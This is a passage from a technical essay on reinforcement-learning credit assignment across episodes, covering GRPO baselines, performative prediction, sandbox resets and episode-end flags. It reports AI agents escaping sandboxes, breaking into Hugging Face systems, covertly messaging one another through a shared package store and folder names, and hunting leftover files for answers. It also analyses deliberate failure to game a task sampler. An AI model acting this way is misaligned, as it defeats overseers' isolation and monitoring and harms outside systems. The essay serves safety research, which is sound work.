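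GRPO's mean includes the attempt itself, which breaks the formal condition, but the harm is trivial. In a group of N attempts, subtracting the full mean from a reward gives exactly (N − 1)/N times the result of subtracting the mean of the other attempts (leave-one-out). With eight attempts, the updates are therefore one eighth smaller, and Han and Hu note that the learning rate absorbs this difference.

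Attempts may also share luck without harm. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) compared groups whose attempts all met the same random tool failures with groups whose attempts met independent ones. The leave-one-out update is unbiased in both cases, as long as the policy samples each attempt independently and the luck doesn't depend on the policy's parameters. In the two-choice game the luck does depend on them, because a more cooperative policy gets more good starts. The update is then unbiased only for the objective that treats the mix of starts as fixed, and that objective favours defecting.

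If every attempt in a group has the same start, the gift cancels out of every comparison, which removes noise. Sakib calls the environment's share of the variance in reward the luck share. In the game at q = ½, the starts contribute a variance of 25 and the agent's choices 0.25, so the luck share is 99%. However, less noise in the comparisons does not guarantee less noise in the gradient. Sakib constructs a case in which sharing luck reduces the variance of the reward differences by 9% but more than doubles the variance of the gradient. When he trained a small tool-using model with shared failures, its final success rate was 5.1 percentage points higher on average across three seeds, but the experiment did not meet his preregistered criterion for learning speed.

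### Attempts that help or harm one another

The leave-one-out proof fails if one attempt can change another's reward. Suppose that cooperating gives 10 points to another attempt in the same group instead of to the next day's agent. Those 10 points raise the average of the other N − 1 attempts by 10/(N − 1), and that average is the baseline for the attempt that gave them. So cooperating costs an attempt the point it could have taken and also raises the standard it has to meet. The average update is

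pq × (1 + 10/(N − 1))

At N = 8 this is 2.43pq toward defecting, compared with pq when the gift goes outside the group. Training penalizes the attempt for helping its sibling.

It also rewards an attempt for harming its siblings. Suppose an action lowers the attempt's own reward by 1 point and one sibling's by 10. In a group of eight, the baseline falls by 10/7, about 1.43, so the attempt's reward relative to the baseline rises by 0.43. Training would make this purely destructive action more common in any group of up to ten attempts. At eleven the two effects cancel, and in larger groups the attempt's own loss outweighs the drop in the baseline.

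This case fails the credit test because the update for giving the gift would change if the gift were worth nothing, or minus 50, even with everything inside the attempt held fixed. This can happen whenever attempts share something they can alter, such as a disk, a cache or a limit on requests to an outside service, even if no line of the code refers to other episodes. In Sakib's simulator, a rate limit depends on each attempt's own history, but if the attempts used a real service through a single account, one attempt could use up the allowance of the rest.

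A baseline taken from a whole batch creates a weaker version of the same problem. Monday's gift raises Tuesday's reward, and if a batch holds N consecutive days of the original game, Tuesday's reward is part of the average that the algorithm compares Monday's reward with. With a leave-one-out average, the average update is pq(1 + 10/N), so the push toward defecting doubles in a batch of ten days and grows by 1% in a batch of a thousand. A running average avoids this because it contains only rewards from before the choice.

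### Dividing by the spread

GRPO's second step is harder to analyse because it divides by a standard deviation that depends on every reward in the group, including the one being judged. Sakib's proof of unbiasedness doesn't cover this step. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, compare four methods and list only GRPO as biased. PPO (in the variant they study) and RLOO are unbiased, and GRPO without the division is proportional to an unbiased estimate.

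In the two-choice game, the bias can't reverse the direction of training as long as attempts don't affect one another and the data comes from the current policy. If the start and the other attempts are held fixed, raising one attempt's reward by a point never lowers its GRPO advantage, because its distance from the mean grows proportionally more than the spread does. Defecting always adds a point, so the average update, which is pq times the resulting change in advantage, is never negative.

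If all the attempts in a group share a start, the result is even cleaner. The gift cancels out of both the mean and the spread. When k of the N attempts defect, the group's update is

√(k(N − k))/N

toward defecting, whether the start was good or bad. It is zero only when all the attempts make the same choice.

The protection depends on defecting being better after both kinds of start. If defecting instead earned 1 point more than cooperating after a bad start and 3 points less after a good one, and 60% of groups had a bad start, defecting would lose 0.6 points on average. An update without the division would then favour cooperating. GRPO would favour defecting, because it scales the 1-point and 3-point gaps to the same size and so favours whichever action earns more in more of the groups.

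Bereket and Leskovec found a distortion of this kind in practice. They trained models to predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome and rewarded each prediction by the log-probability it gave to what actually happened. All predictions in a group faced the same outcome. In a simulated task with 20 categories of question, GRPO drove predictions to the lowest available value when the true probability was below one half and to the highest when it was above. The average calibration error was 0.239, against 0.002 for GRPO without dividing by the spread of rewards in the group. With a 4-billion-parameter language model and data from real gene-editing experiments, the errors were 0.292 and 0.036. As predictions concentrate above one half, their rewards vary more when the outcome is no than when it is yes. Dividing by that larger spread shrinks the penalty for overconfidence, which makes the predictions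 more extreme.

The division also gives extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always or nearly never gets right, as Liu and colleagues showed. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives that, when groups are large, training raises the success rate s itself without the division and (2/π) arcsin √s with it. The division therefore makes a small improvement on a prompt that the model solves 1% of the time count about five times as much as the same improvement on one it solves 50% of the time.

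Another bias appears when developers discard groups whose attempts all succeed or all fail. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that the group mean is correct on average over all groups, but that among the remaining groups it is too high on hard prompts and too low on easy ones. If a model solves a prompt one time in ten and makes eight attempts per group, the remaining groups have an average success rate of about 18%. Correct answers to hard prompts therefore get less credit than they should. Dividing by the spread doesn't remove this bias.

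These biases may make little difference to ordinary performance over a short run. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on school mathematics for 80 steps. The variant without length or spread normalisation reached an accuracy of 0.529 with one seed and 0.544 with the other, compared with 0.526 for the standard version. The gap between the two versions is about the size of the difference between seeds. Accuracy on independent maths problems wouldn't reveal an incentive to affect later episodes anyway, because one answer can't affect the next problem.

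### Rescaling each update before averaging

GRPO's division changes the size of the surprise but keeps the score, which is what makes updates for rare actions larger than updates for common ones. Discarding the size of the whole update is more dangerous. Suppose the agent defects 20% of the time, the baseline is its true expected reward of 8.2, and the algorithm reduces each day's update to its sign before averaging:

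| | How often | Plain update | Sign only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good start, agent defects | 16% | +2.24 | +1 |
| Good start, agent cooperates | 64% | −0.36 | −1 |
| Bad start, agent defects | 4% | −5.76 | −1 |
| Bad start, agent cooperates | 16% | +1.64 | +1 |
| Average | | +0.16 | −0.36 |

The plain update favours defecting and the sign update favours cooperating. At any q, the average of the signs is

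−(1 − 2q)²

so training moves toward cooperation unless the agent chooses each action exactly half the time. This comes close to Carlsmith's fear. A good start makes whatever the agent did more likely, good starts mostly follow cooperation, and the small updates for common actions no longer compensate for how often those actions occur.

The sign update passes the credit test because no day's update depends on what happens the day after. It fails the drift test because every sign would be +1 if the gifts were removed and the baseline adjusted to match. An update that took the sign of only the surprise, then multiplied it by the score, would average zero after each kind of start, so it would not favour cooperation.

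One simple repair is to use a baseline that depends on the start, which makes every plain update in the game positive, so every sign is +1. Another is to average a large batch before taking the sign, so that the gifts cancel.

Real training rarely takes the sign of each episode's update, but some procedures come close, such as limiting the size of each episode's gradient separately. In the table above, a limit of 1 leaves the average slightly positive, at +0.05, and any limit below about 0.82 makes it negative. Limiting the gradient of a whole batch is much safer if the batch is large. PPO with one-episode batches fails for a similar reason when each update is taken to the clipping limit.

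Adam, the standard optimiser for neural networks, might also bring such effects back in. It divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. On the first step of a run, the result is the sign of the gradient. Later, with the usual settings, the first average covers roughly ten updates and the second roughly a thousand, so a single episode barely changes the second and the updates are close to linear again. The risk is therefore greatest with tiny batches at the start of training, or with unusually short averages. These are calculations from the update rules, and they don't show that a model has learned to cooperate in this way in any actual run.

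Capped importance weights cause a related problem. Developers commonly generate responses with one program and compute gradients with another, and the two can give slightly different probabilities to the same token. An importance weight corrects for the difference, but developers often cap it to limit noise. Han and Hu show that with capped weights, adding a constant to every reward can change the average update.

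Suppose, as an exaggerated example, that the generating program defects 40% of the time, the training program computes that probability as 50%, and the weights are capped at 1. With no baseline, the average update is −0.3 after a good start and +0.2 after a bad one. Since 60% of starts are good, training moves by −0.1 a day, toward cooperation. Subtracting the average reward of 6.4 changes this to +0.22, toward defection, even though a baseline should only reduce noise. For weights applied to each token separately, Han and Hu find that a group-mean baseline generally leaves some bias unless the algorithm also subtracts the average weighted score.

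### When a run departs from the average

Even when the average update favours defecting, the agent can cooperate for a long time in a particular run. With no baseline and q = ½, the mean squared update is 27.6 after a good start and 0.125 after a bad one. Nearly all the movement happens on days with a good start, when each update strengthens whatever the agent has just done.

When the baseline is low, most rewards exceed it, so the agent tends to repeat its early choices regardless of their quality. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) call this committal behaviour in *Beyond variance reduction*. When the baseline is high, most updates make the chosen action less likely, so the agent keeps trying alternatives. The paper compares two baselines set equally far above and below the one that minimises gradient variance. Both gave equally noisy gradients, but only the lower baseline led some runs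 to settle on an inferior action.

How long a run can stay stuck depends on the update rule. One example is an agent in the two-choice game that defects 5% of the time and has just had a good start, with no baseline and a learning rate of 0.1. If its policy stayed fixed, it would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of cooperating on each of the next 180 days. Under REINFORCE, each cooperative day makes defecting a little less likely, and the chance rises to about 1 in 10. But the probability of defecting falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of days, which is slow enough that the agent will eventually defect. A defection after a good start produces a large update toward defecting.

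The natural policy gradient instead measures steps by how much they change the action probabilities. For a single sampled action, this effectively divides the update by that action's probability. In the same situation, each cooperative day now cuts the odds of defecting by nearly two thirds. The probability of defecting falls so fast that the agent has about a 92% chance of never defecting again, even though the average update at every point favours defecting.

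Chung and colleagues prove that this kind of lock-in can happen in a simpler problem, with two actions whose rewards are always 1 and 0. With the natural policy gradient and any fixed negative baseline, the agent has a positive probability of picking the worse action forever. In 100 runs at each of three step sizes, with a baseline of −1, the share that ended on the worse action rose from 5% at the smallest step size to 14% and then 22% at the largest. For the plain policy gradient, they prove that the probability of choosing the better action converges to 1, though they observed that runs could stay stuck for a long time. They also construct a three-action problem in which the baseline that minimises variance can lead to permanent failure, while a baseline with higher variance guarantees success.

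*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) extends this to any finite number of actions. Under the plain policy gradient, the shortfall from the best reward converges to zero in probability. Under the natural policy gradient, the policy has some chance of settling permanently on any action, including the worst. The same is true if the algorithm divides each gradient by its length, which in a game with one parameter is the sign update. These two methods converge much faster than the plain one when they have exact gradients, but they lose their guarantee of reaching the best reward when they learn from sampled actions. The paper proves more generally that a method with no outside information about which actions are best can't converge faster than a 1/t rate without some chance of failure.

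Their theorems assume that each action always earns the same reward, which isn't true in the two-choice game. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) allows noisy rewards and shows that a baseline can prevent the lock-in. With the policy's true expected reward as the baseline and suitably small steps, the natural policy gradient reaches the best action with probability 1. The baseline does this by making the updates less aggressive rather than by reducing noise, since the paper finds that the variance of the updates stays unbounded with or without it. As the policy settles on one action, the expected reward approaches that action's reward, so the surprise shrinks and the other actions stay likely enough for the agent to keep trying them.

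The same thing happens in the two-choice game. With no baseline, a cooperative day after a good start has a surprise of 10, no matter how settled the agent is. With the average reward as the baseline, the surprise is 9q, which shrinks to zero as defecting becomes rare. The probability of defecting then falls no faster than about 1/t, even under the natural policy gradient, and the agent will eventually defect. If the baseline also depends on the start, the surprise on cooperative days is −q, and every update moves the agent toward defecting.

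Group baselines don't remove the influence of chance in early sampling. Geodesic, an AI alignment research group, simulated leave-one-out training on a problem with three actions, two of them equally good. Runs that began from the same evenly balanced policy came to favour different actions, depending on what they sampled in the first few steps. The runs differed more with small batches and large learning rates. In another simulation, one action stood for solving a task honestly and another for a trick that earned slightly more. From some starting policies, the average update led to the honest solution within the simulated number of steps, but some individual runs sampled the trick early and learned it instead. Geodesic stresses that these toy models don't prove that language models behave the same way.

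## What if behaviour in one episode changes how the next one starts?

REINFORCE takes each day's start as given, although the agent's policy determines how often good starts occur. Long-run reward can be written as a sum over starts, with the expected reward from each start weighted by how often that start occurs. The REINFORCE update leaves out the policy's effect on those weights.

### Splitting the long-run gradient

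Let d(s) be the long-run share of episodes that open with start s, and V(s) the expected reward of an episode that opens that way. Average reward per episode is then Σ d(s) × V(s). Both factors depend on the policy's parameters, so the gradient has two terms:

Σ d(s) × ∇V(s) + Σ ∇d(s) × V(s)

The left-hand sum (the behaviour term) improves what the agent does from the starts it already gets, while the right-hand sum (the start term) changes which starts it gets.

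In the game, a share p of days have a good start and average 10 + q points, while a share q have a bad start and average q points. The behaviour term is pq, the same as REINFORCE's average update. Raising the log-odds of defecting also makes good starts rarer at a rate of pq. A good start adds 10 points, so the start term is −10pq. At q = ½ the terms are +0.25 and −2.5, which add up to the long-run gradient of −2.25. An ordinary episodic update computes only the behaviour term, so it leaves out the effect of the gift.

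Today's choice in the game affects tomorrow's start and nothing after it. In a real environment one start can influence the next, and so on down a chain. To count the whole chain, let h(s) be the extra reward, summed over all future episodes, that the agent can expect when it opens with s instead of a start drawn from the long-run mix. The start term then equals

Σ d(s) × Σ ∇P(s′ | s) × h(s′)

where P(s′ | s) is the probability that an episode opening with s leads to one opening with s′. In the game at q = ½, h is +5 for a good start and −5 for a bad one.

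The split only works if a "start" includes everything carried over that can affect reward. Krueger and colleagues distinguish two ways a news recommender can shift its own data, by changing who visits and by changing what a given visitor likes to click. If the designers describe a start only as "a user of type A", a change in type A's tastes will look like a change in V, and the behaviour term will seem to contain an effect that belongs in the start term. Including the user's current tastes in the description of the start fixes this.

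### Training with no episodes

Some reinforcement learning has no episodes at all. The agent runs indefinitely, and the algorithm maximises average reward per step. The standard update multiplies the score by

reward − average reward + h(next state) − h(current state)

In the two-choice game at q = ½, the average reward is 5.5. Cooperating after a good start gives 10 − 5.5 + 5 − 5 = 4.5, and defecting gives 11 − 5.5 − 5 − 5 = −4.5. The figures after a bad start are the same. Multiplying each figure by its score gives an update of −2.25 every time, which is the full long-run gradient with no noise.

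The name "average-reward" can mislead, because an algorithm that only subtracts a running average of reward is still REINFORCE with a baseline, and it favours defecting. The h terms add the reward that cooperating now brings in the next episode. If an engineer switches an always-on agent from an episodic update to an average-reward update with these terms, the direction of training changes even though the reward, model and environment stay the same. The incentivized episode, the period over which training rewards the model for its effects, then extends to the end of training.

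### An absent incentive and a hidden one

Suppose gifts no longer arrive, and the designers instead toss a coin each morning to decide whether the agent starts with 10 points. The start distribution is then fixed, so ∇d is zero and no policy can earn more by influencing the next day. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive is absent. If gifts do arrive but the update leaves out the start term, the incentive is present but hidden.

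Both arrangements produce the same average update, +pq, under plain REINFORCE. They differ once someone changes the algorithm:

| Training method | Gifts reach the next day | A coin decides each start |
|---|---|---|
| Plain REINFORCE | +pq | +pq |
| Two days merged into one episode | −4pq | +pq |
| A sampler that always repeats the previous choice | −9pq | +pq |
| Average-reward update | −9pq | +pq |
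| Running average of reward for each action, with choices that repeat nine days in ten | Cooperating averages 9, defecting 2 | Cooperating averages 5, defecting 6 |

With a coin, every method in the table favours defecting, because there is no benefit to later days that any of them could reward. With gifts, only plain REINFORCE favours defecting, so the assurance holds only as long as no one changes the algorithm.

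Fixed starts work only while nothing carries over between episodes. A shared folder or a new task sampler can bring back the incentive to affect later episodes, even if the update rule stays the same. In many organisations, different people maintain the environments and the learning algorithm, and either group can undo its own safeguard without noticing. With both safeguards in place, training rewards effects on later episodes only if both fail.

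Fixing the start distribution also doesn't repair a faulty update. PPO taken to its clipping limit on one-episode batches drifts toward cooperation when gifts arrive. If a coin flip instead makes half the starts good, the same procedure pushes the policy in no particular direction on average. If 60% are good, it strengthens whichever action is already more common. With these fixed odds, the policy has no incentive to serve later episodes, but it still doesn't learn the game.

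### Retraining on data the model has shaped

The same split appears in the study of performative prediction, which concerns predictions that change what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (2020) writes D(θ) for the data that result from deploying a model with parameters θ, and evaluates the model by its expected loss on that data. A natural procedure is to deploy a model, collect the resulting data, fit the best model to it, and repeat. Each fit treats the data as fixed, so it leaves out the effect of θ on D(θ), which is the counterpart of the start term.

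A model is performatively stable if refitting it on the data it brings about returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is evaluated on the data it would bring about. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) notes that a stable model need not be optimal, nor an optimal one stable, and that an optimal model's loss is never higher than a stable one's.

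Retraining doesn't always settle. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives ε < γ/β as a condition under which it does, where ε measures how far the data move when the parameters move, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the loss's gradient can change. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) mentions traffic forecasts, which make a simple example. Suppose a trip would take 30 minutes if the forecast were zero, and each forecast minute leads enough drivers to avoid the road that the trip gets half a minute shorter. With half the squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 1 and ε is 0.5. Successive forecasts of 30, 15, 22.5 and 18.75 approach the stable forecast of 20. If each forecast minute instead shortened the trip by 1.5 minutes, the stable forecast would be 12, but retraining would never reach it from any other forecast.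 A forecast of 13 would lead to 10.5, then 14.25, then about 8.6.

In the two-choice game, the only stable policy is to always defect, but the optimal policy is to always cooperate. *Performative Prediction* proves that stable and optimal models lie close together under certain conditions. The game fails one of these conditions, that the loss is strongly convex, because its reward is linear in p.

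Even with the curvature, how close retraining gets to the optimum depends on how strongly behaviour affects the data. Suppose the agent can give away any amount x. It loses x²/2 points by doing so, and the next day's agent receives k times x. Retraining always settles at x = 0, while the optimum is x = k. The optimum earns 0.005 points a day more than retraining does when k is 0.1, and 50 more when k is 10.

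Researchers in this field usually want the optimum and treat the stable point as an approximation to it. Someone who wants to avoid rewarding a model for its effects on later episodes would prefer the stable point, because a method that includes in its gradient an estimate of how the model changes the data will find the higher-scoring policy by using that policy's influence on later episodes.

### What survives a reset

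Language-model agents increasingly train on real software, and their actions change files, databases and running programs. *CUA-Sandbox* (Yan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for training agents that operate computers. It lists what an environment must not share if it is to be independent, including databases, user files, browser profiles, login sessions, caches, search indexes and temporary channels between programs. Formally, it requires that no two environments can write to the same thing. The system also rejects requests left over from before a reset, because a background job started in one episode could otherwise write into the next.

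Engineers have a strong reason to share some of this machinery. Yan and colleagues' design runs many environments on the same live software while keeping their state separate. It achieved up to 6.2 times the throughput of conventional containers, with 9.2 times less memory per environment. They stress that sharing a process does not by itself establish isolation. If a designer forgot to separate one cache, the system would keep most of these gains, but the reset between episodes would be incomplete.

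Smaller oversights can have the same effect. *Spreadsheet-RL* (2026) gives each attempt its own folder because attempts that share a workbook path could overwrite one another's edits or leak state. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), a model learns to keep notes in files that outlast its context window, but every episode gets a fresh workspace, so the notes help only the episode in which the model wrote them. If the same folder stayed mounted for the next episode, good notes would help that episode too.

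DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, resets some tasks less thoroughly than others. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's platform for running agents during training and evaluation. The platform runs short jobs, such as programming-contest problems, in containers that it reuses after "best-effort cleanup". Most longer tasks get their own sandbox (an isolated computing environment). The short jobs are meant to carry no state, so leftovers may rarely matter, but best-effort cleanup gives weaker assurance than a fresh environment does.

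Huang and colleagues found agents searching leftover platform files and logs for answers. After the engineers restricted access, one agent tried to read a protected file by swapping its contents with another file's, which corrupted the filesystem and forced it to shut down. Another agent crashed an operating-system kernel when its ordinary text search reached system files. Containers on one machine share a kernel, so one agent's mistake can disrupt other tasks on that machine.

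No local reset can undo changes made outside the sandbox. *BunshinRL* (2026), which describes how to copy whole workspaces during training, notes that restoring a workspace cannot undo effects on external services. *Belayer* (2026), a system for recovering interrupted training, guarantees consistent state only where sandboxes prevent writes beyond the container. Its guarantee does not cover remote services or disks on the host machine that agents can write to.

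Users are outside the sandbox too. If a developer trains an assistant on feedback from real conversations, each conversation can change what a user expects and likes when they return, or annoy them enough that they don't return. The developer can sample users at random but cannot undo a conversation's effects on them.

### Notes left for other agents

OpenAI has reported a case in which state passed between training episodes of language-model agents. In July 2026, during cybersecurity evaluations, some of its agents escaped their isolation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to training runs in May.

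Agents in those runs worked in separate sandboxes but could install software from a shared package store called Artifactory, using a shared login. On 8 May an agent had a spreadsheet task that depended on web links it couldn't open. It tried to make the store fetch outside material, failed, and incidentally left a file there. On 12 May an agent in another run couldn't reach a protein database file it needed, so it left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Others began finding such notes the next day and adding their own. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the store, relying in part on information from the notes. The store was outside every sandbox, so the notes remained after an episode ended.

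OpenAI then reviewed earlier training and found another channel. Agents had written notes into shared infrastructure, often as memory for themselves or to test a system, and agents that came across the notes inferred that they could collaborate. Training reinforced the behaviour. During one run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly level, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

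This shows that behaviour in some episodes changed the conditions of others, but it is much weaker evidence that training rewarded agents for helping later episodes. Reading a useful note raises the reader's own reward, so per-episode credit is enough to reinforce reading. Asking for a file can also raise the asker's reward if another agent replies before the episode ends. The equivalent of giving away 10 points would be a note that takes effort to write and helps only later agents. OpenAI's explanation is that the habit generalised from training in which agents collaborate through an official tool, which does not require credit across episodes.

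Deleting the notes did not stop agents from leaving new ones. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that when OpenAI rebuilt the store in early July, the rebuild wiped the message board as a side effect. By 8 July, agents running on a model trained while the board existed had built another one, encoding messages in folder names.

### Task samplers that respond to success

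The way an episode starts can depend on the model's earlier behaviour even when every sandbox is clean, because the training program may choose tasks based on how well the model has been doing. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) uses two samplers that do this to train a model whose copies work together as an organisation.

One sampler chooses among 147 environments, each a collection of related tasks. It tracks the trend in each environment's average reward, smoothed over about 140 training steps, and samples an environment in proportion to exp(|trend|/0.1). An environment with a trend of 0.1 is therefore sampled about 2.7 times as often as one with no trend. Because the formula uses the trend's absolute value, an environment where reward is falling is sampled as often as one where it is rising at the same rate. A policy could therefore make an environment appear more often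 by getting worse at it.

The other sampler chooses tasks within an environment. The model makes 16 attempts at a task, and the task's score reflects how much the rewards for those attempts differed from their average. With pass-or-fail rewards, the score is highest when half the attempts succeed and zero when all succeed or all fail. Once the sampler has tried every task, it ranks them by score and mostly picks tasks with probability proportional to 1/rank. A policy that could always solve a task but failed half its attempts would move that task to the top of the ranking.

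The update that Zarov and colleagues describe doesn't give the model credit for making later tasks easier. It compares attempts at the same task, so an easier task raises the rewards of all 16 attempts and their average together. Any incentive to do so is therefore hidden. Their third curriculum doesn't create one even in principle, because the time limit for each task rises with the step number, from two hours to just over five, however well the model does. *CodeMidas* (2026), a method for building coding tasks, also avoids the problem, because it uses a screening model only once, before training starts, to drop tasks that are always or never solved.

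A simple example shows when it would pay to fail on purpose. Suppose success on a task earns 1 point, and each failure leads the sampler to make the next n tasks easier, raising the expected reward on each by 0.4. Let s be the model's chance of success if it tries. Trying earns s now, and with probability 1 − s the model fails anyway and gets the easier tasks. Failing on purpose earns nothing now and 0.4n later. The advantage of trying is

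s + (1 − s) × 0.4n − 0.4n = s × (1 − 0.4n)

With full credit across episodes, trying is better at n = 2, where the easier tasks are worth 0.8 points, but failing is better from n = 3, where they are worth 1.2. This threshold doesn't depend on how often the model solves the task, since s only scales the result. With per-episode credit, the advantage of trying is s, so failing is never better, however many tasks it would make easier. Failing wouldn't be better with full credit either if the algorithm measured each later reward against a baseline for that task's difficulty, because the baseline would rise as the tasks got easier.

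The example assumes that the effects of several failures add up and that later tasks can still get easier. If the sampler limited how easy tasks could get, repeated failure would benefit the model less, though the first few failures could still increase its total reward across episodes.

### Practice without reward

An update that gives no credit for causing a start can still produce very different models depending on which starts come up. Change the two-choice game so that there are no gifts, but cooperating earns 3 points more than defecting if the agent cooperated the day before, and defecting earns 1 point more if it defected. The agent still can't see what it did yesterday. The behaviour term is now

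pq × (q − 3p) = pq × (1 − 4p)

If the agent begins by cooperating more than a quarter of the time, it mostly practises on days when cooperating is better, and the average update moves it toward constant cooperation. If it begins below a quarter, it moves toward constant defection. Both end points are performatively stable. Two training runs with the same reward and update rule can therefore end with opposite policies, because their initial policies led to different starting conditions in later episodes.

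The drift test would flag this game, although no action gets credit for what it causes the next day. Holding the mix of starts fixed stops the first policy from affecting what the runs learn, but the choice of mix still affects it. Both runs would learn to cooperate if 60% of days were treated as following a defection, and to defect if 80% were.

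## Where can credit cross the end of an episode in the code?

Training code often stores many episodes end to end in one long record, so it has to mark where each one stops. If a boundary is unmarked or badly marked, credit can cross it in two ways. The sum of rewards that multiplies an action's score can include rewards from the next episode, or the gradient of a later episode's loss can flow back into computation the model did in an earlier one.

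### Returns, critics and the end-of-episode flag

When an episode has many steps, the algorithm credits each action with its return, the sum of the rewards that follow it, usually discounted by γ per step:

return = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) treats γ as a way to reduce noise that introduces some bias. Discounting effectively drops rewards that are much more than 1/(1 − γ) steps away, which is about 100 steps at γ = 0.99.

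Observed returns are noisy because they include the luck of every later step. Many algorithms therefore replace some of the rewards with a critic's prediction, V(s), of the return from state s. This is bootstrapping. The simplest version looks one step ahead:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Generalized advantage estimation adds up these terms with a second weight, λ, between 0 and 1:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

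At λ = 0, the algorithm uses one observed reward and the critic's estimate of the later rewards. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the observed return minus V(sₜ). An inaccurate critic can bias the update at any λ below 1.

Neither the return nor the sum of δ terms stops by itself. Programs stop them with a flag, eₜ, which is 1 on the last step of an episode and 0 otherwise, and compute the advantages backwards from the end of the record:

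δₜ = rₜ + γ(1 − eₜ)V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Aₜ = δₜ + γλ(1 − eₜ)Aₜ₊₁

The flag appears in both lines. In the first, it excludes the predicted value of the next episode's start, and in the second, it excludes the rewards and predictions that come after that start.

White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, describes the end of an episode as an ordinary transition to the next start, with a discount of zero. Someone sets that discount, and it need not be exactly zero. White's example is a simulated taxi that fetches a passenger and then drives to a destination, with a penalty for turning that doubles once the passenger is aboard. With a discount of zero at the pickup, the taxi took the route with the fewest turns to the passenger, which left it badly placed for the second leg, and it scored −8 in total. With a discount of 0.1 at the pickup, which let through a tenth of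 the normal credit, it approached from a better direction and scored −7.7.

The zero also has to be in the right place. When White attached it to being at the pickup point with a passenger, instead of to picking one up, the taxi collected its passenger and then circled the pickup point indefinitely, because each return cut off the negative rewards from the rest of the journey.

### Removing the flag from the two-choice game

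Each day of the two-choice game is a complete episode, so the flag is always 1. The advantage is therefore the day's reward minus V(s), and the average update is pq toward defecting. Suppose a programmer forgets the flag in both lines.

If the critic can see whether a day began with a gift, it learns that a good start is worth 10 more than a bad one. Cooperating today therefore raises V(sₜ₊₁) by 10, which adds 10γ to today's δ, while defecting adds 1 through today's reward. Everything else in δ is the same for both actions, so the advantage of defecting exceeds that of cooperating by 1 − 10γ. Writing A_D and A_C for the two advantages, the average update is

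q × p × A_D + p × (−q) × A_C = pq(A_D − A_C) = pq(1 − 10γ)

V(sₜ₊₁) already includes the gift, so the later δ terms average zero whatever the agent did today, and λ does not change the average update. Training pushes the agent toward cooperation once γ exceeds 0.1. At γ = 0.99 and q = ½, the average update is about −2.2, close to the full long-run gradient of −2.25.

If the critic can't see the start, V is the same number every day. Today's δ then favours defecting by 1, as it should. But tomorrow's δ contains tomorrow's observed reward, including any gift, and it enters today's advantage with weight γλ. The average update is

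pq(1 − 10γλ)

With the common settings γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, this is about −2.1 at q = ½. With λ = 0, it is pq again.

A critic that is still learning falls between these cases. If it values a good start at h points more than a bad one, the average update is

pq(1 − γ[10λ + (1 − λ)h])

At λ = 0, an untrained critic (h = 0) makes training favour defecting. This reverses once h exceeds 1/γ (about 1), when the critic has learned only a tenth of the true difference. A short trial at the start of training could therefore show no problem.

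Forgetting the flag in just one line can be harmless with one critic and harmful with another:

| Where the flag is missing | Trained critic that sees the start | Critic that can't see the start |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | pq | pq |
| Only in δ | pq(1 − 10γ) | pq |
| Only in the running sum | pq | pq(1 − 10γλ) |
| In both | pq(1 − 10γ) | pq(1 − 10γλ) |

Every faulty case in the table fails the credit test, because the update for Monday's choice would change if Monday's gift were worth nothing.

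In longer episodes, the leak fades with distance from the boundary. At γ = 0.99, an action 1,000 steps before the end gets only 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, of the normal credit for the next episode, while the last few actions get nearly all of it. Language-model training commonly uses γ = 1, so the leak does not fade. If rewards are mostly positive, γ = 1 also makes the mistake easier to notice, because the critic's predictions keep rising instead of settling. At γ = 0.99 they settle, but in the game at q = ½ they average 550 instead of 5.5.

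### Time limits

Sometimes programmers leave the flag out on purpose. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) distinguish tasks that really end after a fixed time from tasks that designers cut short only to give the agent more varied practice. They argue that in the first kind, the agent should know how much time it has left. When they gave this information to an agent controlling a simulated one-legged robot in 300-step episodes, it learned to throw the robot forward just before the limit. The robot would have fallen only after the episode ended, so the fall did not reduce the agent's reward.

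In the second kind of task, stopping the sum at the limit wrongly teaches the critic that no more reward was available. Pardo and colleagues therefore keep bootstrapping at the cut-off:

target = r, if the task itself has ended

target = r + γV(s′), otherwise, including at a time limit

With this change, an agent trained on 200-step episodes learned to keep the same robot hopping for at least a million steps, or two hours. Estimating the agent's horizon from its episode length would have understated it by a factor of thousands.

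Even so, this method does not by itself reward effects on later episodes. The old episode stops at state s′, and the environment then resets. Pardo and colleagues note that the agent never experiences a transition from s′ to the start of the next episode. V(s′) estimates the return the old episode would have earned from s′ onward if it had continued. On Carlsmith's definition, such a forecast doesn't lengthen the incentivized episode, for the same reason that an overseer's forecast doesn't lengthen it in MONA.

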